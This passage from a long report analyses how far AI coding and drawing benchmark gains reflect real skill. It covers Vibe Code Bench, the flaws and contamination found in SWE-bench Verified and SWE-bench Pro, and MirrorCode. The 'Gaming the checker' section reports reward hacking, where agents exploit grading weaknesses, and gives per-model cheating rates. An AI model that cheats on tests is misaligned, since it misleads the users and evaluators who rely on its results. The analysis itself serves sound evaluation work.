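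Testing an interface by clicking through it still misses any fault that no test covers. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes an interface that GPT-5 built for exploring whether a business could reach $950,000. The controls responded and the numbers changed, but the interface wrongly reported that the target was out of reach, with a highest prediction of $933,027. A tester who only checked that the controls worked would have passed it. Catching the error requires a test with the right answer from another source, just as the median function needed a test with an even-length list.

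### Drawings of other subjects

Tom Gally, a professional translator, extended the pelican test in November 2025. With Claude's help he wrote prompts such as "an octopus operating a pipe organ" and "a starfish driving a bulldozer", then ran 30 of them on nine leading models. No model was best at everything. In Willison's account, Gemini 3 Pro drew the best steam engine for a butterfly to inspect, while DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's looked like a floating brown pill with barely any chimney. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the best excavator for a sloth to drive, while the sloth drawn by the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 was hard to recognise. Willison thought the collection gave a very good indication of which models draw best. It covers only one month, so it shows little about how fast they improve.

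Cipriano and colleagues used 1,616 captions at three levels of difficulty. The hardest describe several objects in particular numbers and positions. To score the drawings, the researchers trained a model judge on more than 10,000 human ratings, from 1 (unrelated to the caption) to 5 (faithful to it). On drawings outside its training data, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.75, compared with 0.68 for the best judge without this training.

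GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 2.49 on this scale. GPT-5 mini, a small model from the next generation, averaged 3.61, and Claude Sonnet 5, from mid-2026, averaged 3.99. Fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's files failed to display, so most of the gain must come from what the drawings depicted. The models also differ in maker and size, so the benchmark shows the direction of progress more reliably than its speed.

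Rankings also depend on the scorer. One of the CLIP versions that Cipriano and colleagues adapted to SVG ranked GPT-5 nano first, ahead of Sonnet 5, but their trained judge gave GPT-5 nano only 2.85.

### Copying a page and building a site

Vision2Web consists of 193 tasks based on real websites. In 100 of them, the agent copies a single static page at desktop, tablet and phone sizes. In 66 it builds several linked pages, and in the remaining 27 it builds a full site, with features such as user accounts and stored data. A model judge compares each page with the design, and the clicking agent works through 1,255 test cases. These are some results for models from 2025, which He and colleagues ran in OpenHands, a framework that turns a language model into a coding agent:

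| Model | Static page: match to design | Full site: match to design | Full site: functional checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.8 | 11.7 | 22.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.4 | 38.4 | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 44.7 | 18.3 | 49.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the four models at copying a single page and the worst at building a full site. GPT-5 made the least faithful copies, but its full sites passed more than twice as many functional checks as Gemini's. Single-page copies would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between the two to build a shop.

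A visual score of 38 and a functional score of 58 can't be compared directly, because the first measures how closely blocks of a page resemble a picture and the second counts passed checks. So although every model in the table has a higher number for function, the full sites didn't necessarily work better than they looked. The similarity of 0.79 and the success rate of 52% can't be compared directly either. It is safer to compare models, or generations of models, on one scale at a time.

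A short demonstration would not reveal most of the functional failures. Opus 4.5 passed 66% of the navigation tests, but only 43% of those that required the site to keep track of its own state and 33% of those involving files. He et al. found that agents often built the usual path through a site but left out boundary cases and error conditions. On the full sites, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 48.6% of the checks, about twice the share that Sonnet 4.5 passed.

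Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, provide a more direct comparison of progress in looks and function. Their Webdev-Bench has 40 tasks in which a simulated user asks for one change after another, with 1,125 checklist items that the coding agent never sees. An agent operates the finished page and grades every item. The researchers ran GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.4 with the same tools, time limits and judge:

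| Score out of 100 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 64.0 | 72.7 | 8.7 |
| Functional | 65.8 | 70.0 | 4.2 |
| Interaction | 74.6 | 81.0 | 6.4 |

Appearance improved most, but everything else improved too. With only 40 tasks, the difference between gains of 8.7 and 4.2 could easily be due to chance.

Dou and colleagues also trained a model, WebCoder-27B, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They rewarded it for meeting a checklist of visual and functional requirements, and gave no reward if the page failed to build or display. On Webdev-Bench, its interaction score rose from 79.8 to 90.8 and its visual score from 77.9 to 81.9, so its pages worked better without looking worse.

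Functional scores often combine gains in how many projects run with gains in the quality of those that do. On Vision2Web's linked pages, WebCoder-27B raised the average of the visual and functional scores by about half, from 41.1 to 62.4. But the share of projects that ran at all rose by about two thirds, from 48.5% to 80.3%. Projects that don't run score zero, so the whole gain could have come from more projects running, with no improvement in the quality of those that did.

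### Applications made from a description

The largest measured gains are in Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), which gives no credit for appearance. A coding agent receives a non-technical description of a web application, less than a page long, and has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. One sample task is Zeeter, a small social network where people post messages, follow each other, leave comments and search. An agent then opens the application in a browser and runs 20 to 60 tests of several steps each. A test passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. The application's score is the share of tests it passes, and the model's score is the average over all applications.

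Vals AI ran every model again when it revised the benchmark in February 2026, so old and new models are on the same scale. These scores are from its November leaderboard, all in OpenHands:

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 20.1% | GPT-5.4: 67.4% | GPT-6 Astra: 89.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5: 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.7: 71.0% | Claude Fable 5.2: 93.8% |
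| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 14.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 32.0% | Gemini 4 Argon: 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that the applications work better. An application that looked good but had buttons that didn't work would score close to zero, and Vals AI classes the benchmark as proprietary, which makes contamination less likely than with a public one. Even Fable 5.2 still occasionally produces an application that fails most of its tests.

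But the way the benchmark counts successes makes the rise look steeper than the underlying change. Suppose each test has ten steps and each step succeeds independently of the others. If each step works 80% of the time, the chance that at least nine of the ten work is about 38%. If that reliability rises to 95%, the chance rises to about 91%. A 15-point improvement in each step's reliability therefore raises the score by more than 50 points.

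This may help to explain why OpenAI's models gained 47 points on Vibe Code Bench between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but only about 4 points on the functional part of Webdev-Bench. The tasks also differ. GPT-5 already delivered a running page in all 40 Webdev-Bench tasks, whereas a Vibe Code Bench application may need a database, logins and payments to work together. Vals AI found that weaker models often got stuck connecting an application's visible part to its database, and some never managed it. Much of the gain on Vibe Code Bench therefore probably comes from getting complicated applications to run at all.

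The framework around the model also affects the score. GPT-5.5 scored 69.9% in OpenHands and 58.2% in OpenAI's own Codex, a gap as large as some between successive models.

### Do the models that draw well also code well?

Willison's impression was that drawing and usefulness had come apart by 2026. Published scores are a thin basis for checking this. Only three models have both a drawing score from Cipriano and colleagues and a score on Vibe Code Bench:

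| Model | Drawing, out of 5 | Web applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.99 | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.61 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.42 | 20.2% |

Sonnet 5 ranks first in both drawing and building applications, and the other two models swap second and third place. If the two rankings were unrelated, the same model would still come first in both a third of the time, so a correlation across only three models would be meaningless. Sonnet 5 was about a tenth better than GPT-5 mini at drawing, but its applications passed nearly six times as many tests.

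On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug repair, Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 76.2% and GPT-5 74.9%, according to figures that Willison (2025) collected from launch announcements. The three were almost level on that benchmark, but in Vision2Web Gemini was clearly the best of them at copying a page and GPT-5 was clearly the best at making a full site function. There is evidently no single ranking for "general coding", so a model's rank on a drawing test could agree with its rank on one coding benchmark and contradict its rank on another.

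### Games that people can play

Games are a harder test than most web pages, since the rules, controls and graphics have to work together many times a second. Senko Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* (2026) is an informal collection of four games that various models built from a single prompt: Minesweeper, a small real-time strategy game, a Minecraft-style block world and a flight simulator. Visitors can play each version in a browser to check whether the soldiers obey orders or the plane responds to the controls, which a screenshot can't show.

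The entries from August 2025, including GPT-5's, are all Minesweeper games. The strategy game appears in February 2026, and the block world and flight simulator follow in July. On 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 built a flight simulator in 46 minutes for $11. Rašić gives no scores, but he records some repairs. He corrected several syntax errors by hand in a Minesweeper game from Google's small Gemma 4-12B, and Sonnet 5's strategy game needed one bug fix after he reported the problem.

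The harder games reflect what Rašić thought was worth asking for. He also changed his method, since the 2025 models answered once, while most of the recent ones worked as coding agents at high reasoning settings. The collection is good evidence of what someone can now get from one prompt, but weaker evidence of how much of the progress comes from the models themselves.

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) measured games of this kind more strictly. The researchers gave four coding agents 108 game descriptions, with an empty folder for each build, and a typical build took several hours. To test function, they fixed a list of requirements before seeing any game, then wrote tests to suit each game's code. For example, to check that an attack spent 30% of its time winding up, a test might read a stored duration in one game but have to time the attack in another. Model judges separately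 rated recordings of play for 3D presentation (how well the picture conveys what is happening) and playability (whether the controls respond and the player knows what to do next).

| Model | Function | 3D presentation | Playability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 do equally well on functional tests, but Astra's games look much better, and players strongly preferred them in blind comparisons. The records of how the agents worked suggest that players were responding partly to function, since some of what a reviewer might dismiss as polish affects whether a game works properly. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game. The two OpenAI models spent around 90% of theirs on building and running the whole game,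 which is where an agent finds a camera that points the wrong way or a blow that lands without touching anyone. The functional tests could miss both faults because they examined the rules in the code, not what appeared on the screen.

None of the four comes near the scores that the leading models reach on web applications, although the tests are too different for an exact comparison. Games in other benchmarks were also left unfinished. In *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026), agents working alone produced games that reached their ending in only 16% of runs. Engineers using coding agents built versions that scored close to the maximum, so the tasks were feasible. In the 140 tasks of *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), most of the stronger agents produced games that started but often lacked some of the requested rules and content. These games still scored higher on their rules than on their presentation,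 and one would expect the opposite from models that had learned only to make their work look good.

The measured function of web applications has improved along with their appearance, and the gain in function is too large to be an effect of better styling. Nobody has used the same judges to score both looks and function from GPT-5 through the models of late 2026, so we don't know which improved more. An attractive opening scene in a large game is still poor evidence that anyone can play it to the end.

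## How much of the rise in coding benchmark scores is skill?

The coding scores that companies most often quote come from repairs to existing software. These repairs usually have no visible result, and hidden tests decide whether they count. On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark of this kind, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026 and had passed 95% by June. An agent can pass the tests without much skill if its training data contained the answer or the tests are too lax, and a faulty test can reject a correct repair.

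### From bug report to score

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the pull request that fixed it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of these tasks were unfair, so the company had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each task. In August 2024, it released SWE-bench Verified, which contains the 500 tasks that passed review.

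One of the 500 concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Someone had reported that Django accepted usernames with an invisible line break at the end. These are the pattern that checked usernames and its replacement:

```
^[\w.@+-]+$
^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

Both are meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so the old pattern accepted text ending in a line break. `\Z` matches only at the very end. The entire fix was to replace `$` with `\Z` in two places.

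The agent gets the bug report and the unrepaired project. Its patch has to pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking any that passed before. For Django, a suitable test would try a username with a line break at the end. The agent never sees the tests, and it gets no credit for the task if its patch fails even one.

Scores also depend partly on how the benchmark is run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes that research group's setup. The group cuts the agent off from the internet and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human-written fix. It also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers. In February 2026 the group upgraded the models' tools and raised their token limits, and scores improved significantly. Anyone who compares scores from before and after such an upgrade will mistake some of the effect of the new setup for improvement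 in the models.

### Faulty tests and the 84% ceiling

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It selected 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The reviewers judged that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

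Most of the flaws were tests that reject correct repairs. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail of the original repair that isn't in the task description. For example, the tests for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. The original change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

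Of the 138 audited tasks, 59.4% were flawed. Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier error-rate estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that relied only on the task descriptions might be expected to score no higher than about 84%.

Scores kept rising. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on the new model, gave a score of 93.9%, averaged over five trials. An analyst on the forum LessWrong, commenting under *claude mythos system card preview*, had assumed that the benchmark levelled off well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5.

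Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% is about 470 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI had found flaws in 82 of the tasks. Even if Mythos Preview passed all of the other 418, it must also have passed about 52 of the flawed ones, or 63%. By the same calculation, Mythos 5 passed at least 73% of the flawed tasks.

Memory is one explanation for how a model passes a flawed task, but some flawed tasks can be passed without it. OpenAI said the flaws made tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and it had selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them occasionally. A programmer who knows Pylint's naming conventions might well name the new function `get_annotation`, and a model that guesses the name in one attempt out of three will get, on average, a third of the credit for that task. A careful programmer who opened the SymPy function might notice the other two problems and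 fix them too, which would be a sign of skill, since working code has to handle cases that the request did not spell out.

The flaws matter most for the latest gains. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%. Mythos Preview scored 13.1 points higher, a gain of about 66 tasks. Because 82 tasks were flawed, the whole gain could in principle have come from them, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether Mythos Preview was any better than Opus 4.6 at the other tasks.

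### Evidence of memorised answers

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, another Django task, needs a new setting called `edit_only`, which the report does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django had introduced it in version 4.1. The model was using knowledge of a later version of Django to repair an earlier one.

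OpenAI then searched systematically by giving GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution of each task and having it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. A judge model rated how much specific information about the task each answer contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three questioned models could reproduce the reference solution or exact wording from the description for some tasks.

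Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of the Django username task and produced both the report and the repair. The repair alone would be weak evidence of memorization, since any competent programmer who read the report might write the same few characters. But the model also gave the correct line numbers, which nobody can work out without seeing the file. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from a different project.

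The search showed that the answers were in the models, but not how often a model uses them when it does a task without being prompted to recall them. OpenAI writes that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or for how many of the 500 tasks the search succeeded. It nevertheless concluded that further gains mostly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting scores.

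Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own model after screening for memorised answers. A version of Claude compared every patch with the reference solution and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the solution. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments or identical code where other approaches were available, and ignored similarities that any competent solution would have. Anthropic also checked separately for copied comments. If any model's attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic removed that task for all the models and recalculated the scores.

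At a deliberately strict setting, this removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks from each version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 of the 13.1 points remained on SWE-bench Verified. The lead also held at every other setting, apart from noise where very few tasks were left. Anthropic concluded that memorisation did not explain the improvement, and added that Mythos Preview had made similar gains on internal benchmarks that had not appeared in any training data.

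This is good evidence that the model did not succeed by reciting patches. The screen would be less likely to catch `edit_only` memory, in which a model remembers one crucial name and writes the rest of the code itself. Anthropic also found that Mythos Preview kept its pass rate on the suspicious tasks while the older models did worse on them, and it acknowledges that this is consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder ones. Skill and memory probably both contributed. The credit for one pass can't sensibly be divided between them, because Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution at the end and reproduced that solution's helper functions exactly.

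### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor in which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which require longer changes, usually to several files. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

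An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated each one, running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This route confirmed 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The faults fall into four kinds, and most of them lower scores:

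| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on details that the task never mentions, so correct work fails | Down |
| Underspecified prompt | The task leaves out a requirement that the hidden tests check | Down |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the request, so incomplete work passes | Up |
| Misleading prompt | The task points toward behaviour that the tests reject | Down |

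Low-coverage tests are also the fault on which the two reviews differed most. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. The difference matters because this is the one fault that makes models look better than they are. It is also easy to miss, since people rarely complain about tasks that models pass.

The best score is again higher than the share of sound tasks. A pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. About 69 tasks had low-coverage tests as their main fault, which makes a task easier to pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose faults should have made them harder. Memory, luck and good guesses could have helped, as they could on SWE-bench Verified.

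Broken tasks alone cannot explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, which amounts to about 417 more tasks passed. Even if the engineers were right about all 249 broken tasks, and the best model went from failing all of them to passing all of them, the other 168 new passes must have come from the 482 sound tasks. The pass rate on those tasks therefore rose by at least about 35 percentage points.

Memorisation could still account for some of that. Anthropic saw signs of it on SWE-bench Pro too, though Mythos Preview kept most of its lead after Anthropic screened for it. The newsletter analysis *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and mentioned memorisation as a possible concern. If memorisation explained that whole difference, it would account for one or two of the eight months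 of progress.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro by then, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% in Anthropic's June figures, while Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But the kinds of faults OpenAI described would have affected every company's models, and the engineers OpenAI hired found more of them than its agents did.

### Gaming the checker

A model can also earn credit without doing the intended task by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It is a natural result of the training described earlier, which rewards a model whenever its code passes. ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports a warning from the company Datacurve that scores may be misleading on any benchmark where an agent can access the original solution.

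In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The table combines these two sources with figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

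| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates can't be used to correct benchmark scores. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary or reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, which may not involve passing tests, and its scenarios are not a sample of benchmark tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate therefore doesn't mean that 62.8% of its passes elsewhere are false. But a programmer who compares two models by their test results alone could miss that one is far more likely than the other to pass the tests without doing the job.

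The figures are weak evidence about change over time because they come from one set of tests at one date. Google's newer model cheats much less than its older one, but the two belong to different product lines.

### Tasks that nobody had published

The obvious way to avoid contamination is to use problems whose solutions have never been public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such tasks. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote them for software projects they knew well. They could not base a task on a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Toptal released 24 of the tasks and is withholding the other 76.

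A typical request has only 148 words, but a typical reference solution adds or removes 471 lines. The graders are also checked for the faults that OpenAI found. Each must give the reference solution full marks and the untouched project zero. For 35 tasks, the grader must also accept a different valid solution, which guards against overly strict tests, and for 30 it must reject a patch written to cheat.

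Unlike SWE-bench, the benchmark gives partial credit. If a task has three requirements worth 50%, 30% and 20%, an agent that meets only the first two scores 80%. If the task's author marked the missing requirement as essential, the score is capped, for example at 60%. Some tasks also have conditions that a maintainer would never give up, such as leaving the project's own tests alone, and an agent that breaks one scores zero. The caps and zeros lower the overall score of the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, by 3.7 points.

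Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which gives none. Opus 5.5 fully solved the task in 26.6% of its runs.

The changes are larger than most in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult. A benchmark selected that way will produce low scores however good the models are, so the result doesn't mean that the model's true ability is 26.6% or that the scores above 90% were an illusion. The researchers also raised scores slightly by discarding and repeating runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5, though a user would have experienced those runs as failures.

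Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) goes further by using code that was never public. The company licensed working software from real businesses, including an events app with more than 200,000 users. In one task, a billing system sends every invoice without tax, and the agent has to make it charge each customer the right tax. The rules differ between businesses, some customers are exempt, and some rates have to come from an outside service. Specific Labs ran each of eight models eight times on each task.

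Four models appear in both benchmarks, and Opus 5.5 only in the first:

| Model | ExpertCrowd-SWE, with partial credit | ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs fully solved | Real-SWE, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 33.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 31.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 23.8% |

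GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of Fable 5.1 on one benchmark and behind it on the other. The two benchmarks give the models different tools. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks, so a five-point lead on it amounts to four runs out of 80, and its results are not a sound basis for choosing between the two models.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, but its uneven benchmark scores are not clear evidence that cheating inflated them. It came within a point of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, another benchmark of newly written tasks, but trailed it by 27 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also came within a point of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, and it fell even further on ExpertCrowd-SWE, to 32.5%. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the wider gaps on ExpertCrowd-SWE to harder combinations of work, partial credit and rules based on what maintainers reject. They also caution that the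 two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison.

### Do newer models lead on new tasks too?

Judging how much of the past rise is skill requires testing an older and a newer model on the same unfamiliar tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE collected all its runs from recent models between 1 and 10 October 2026, so it offers only a ranking at one date.

Real-SWE offers a hint because it includes two generations of OpenAI's models in the same coding tool. The success rate rose from 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of 14 successful runs out of 80. Each model had eight runs per task, so the whole gain could have come from just two tasks that the old model failed and the new one solved reliably.

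Anthropic reported a better comparison in June. FrontierCode, made by the company Cognition, has 150 tasks that maintainers wrote from changes to their own projects. Its hidden tests and checklists ask for more than SWE-bench does. These are the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Fable 5:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 95.0 | 6.4 |
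| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 80.0 | 10.8 |
| FrontierCode, main set | 34.3 | 46.3 | 12.0 |
| FrontierCode, Diamond set | 13.4 | 29.3 | 15.9 |

Fable 5's advantage grew on the newer benchmark, whereas it should have shrunk if it had come mainly from familiarity with the old ones. It grew partly because a model at 88.6% has little room left to improve, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable, but the lead clearly did not vanish. The evidence is limited because Anthropic published these figures about its own models, and because FrontierCode's tasks come from public pull requests, which training data could include.

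Vals AI's private benchmark of web applications supports the same conclusion over a longer period, with leading models going from about 20% to about 90% in a year. However, it tests building new applications, and nobody has published a comparable series for repairs to private code. Overall, most of the rise in benchmark scores looks like skill, at least at producing changes that pass well-made tests. The last ten points or so on SWE-bench Verified deserve the least trust. Whether maintainers would accept the changes that pass is a separate question, as is how well models perform on projects that take days.

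### Publishing the audits

Outsiders can't recalculate any of these scores with the faulty tasks removed, because OpenAI published its totals but not its verdict on each task. Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding agents, objects to this in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), an article accepted by the journal *Communications of the ACM*. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

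The trail would accompany every score and record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to keep answers out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, that part would also get its own score. Anyone could then look up how Mythos Preview did on the 418 SWE-bench Verified tasks without known flaws and how it did on the other 82, a question the ceiling arithmetic leaves open.

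Ganhotra bases his case partly on the companies' own warnings about memorisation. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted beside the SWE-bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic included a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies kept quoting the scores. He wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, which can avoid contamination but which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

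Publishing the details of an audit can spoil the benchmark. A list of the names that hidden tests require is part of the answer key, and once public it can end up in the next model's training data. This matters little for SWE-bench Verified, whose answers are already public, but a great deal for a benchmark that depends on secrecy. Totals and second scores are safer to publish than details of individual tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan something similar for ExpertCrowd-SWE. An independent judge will re-examine a sample of the grading, and they will publish how often it disagrees.

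## Can models now produce large programs that work?

In SWE-bench and its successors, models repair existing projects whose developers have already made most of the design decisions. Building a whole program takes thousands more decisions, and benchmark makers can't write a test for each one. Some researchers avoid this problem by having models copy an existing program. A computer can then run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the results, so tidy code or an attractive screen doesn't raise the score.

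### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark of this kind, which the group built with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities (small tools run by typing commands), bioinformatics tools, programming-language interpreters and compression programs. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and it can run the original program on any input, but it can't read the source code or go online. It has to design the whole program itself.

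Each target comes with hundreds or thousands of tests, and the copy must print exactly the same text as the original on all of them, including error messages. According to Epoch AI, the agent never sees about a third of the tests, so a stored list of right answers would not pass. Scoring takes place in a separate environment without the original, so a copy can't pass by running it. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

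Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a niche command for changing dates. Gotree therefore remains unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though few of its users would notice the difference.

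The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 fully solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32%. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%, all of them simpler programs such as a calendar utility. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt a large one, even though one attempt at one of the largest ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

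The unsuccessful copies typically passed at least 90% of their tests, so many would look finished in a short trial. If a copy handles 95% of inputs correctly, someone who tries ten unrelated commands has about a 60% chance of seeing no fault.

The original programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and had failed to rebuild others despite signs of memorisation. Some tasks also require the agent to write the copy in a language other than the original's, such as Ada, so it can't simply reproduce the original code. It could still remember how the original was organised, and Epoch AI does not rule out that memory helped.

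Results depend heavily on which programs are chosen and how much help the agent gets. *ProgramBench* sets a similar task for 200 open-source projects, but provides only the compiled program and its documentation. On its May 2026 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 fully solved one of them (0.5%) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5%. MirrorCode's agents also get example tests, a tool for running them and a very large budget, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.5% and 44%.

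*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take volunteer teams years. As with MirrorCode, the work suits agents because a computer can check each rebuilt piece against the original game. But people tend to publish the rebuilds that succeed, so a benchmark is better evidence of how often agents fail.

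### Improving on published research code

An agent doesn't need better ideas than a program's author to copy the program exactly. In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a harder standard. They took software that researchers had released with a paper, deleted the part that was the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write a replacement that beat it. The benchmark has 48 tasks, in fields from databases to robotics. All but one are based on a paper, and the exception is an original code-breaking challenge.

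In one task, an agent has five hours to fill in the empty key functions of a project that speeds up video generation by estimating parts of the calculation. Along the way, it can submit versions and see how they score on practice cases. At the end, it chooses a final version, which a judge program runs on cases the agent has never seen. To pass, that version must take at most 96% of the original's time on every clip and keep several measures of image quality within narrow limits.

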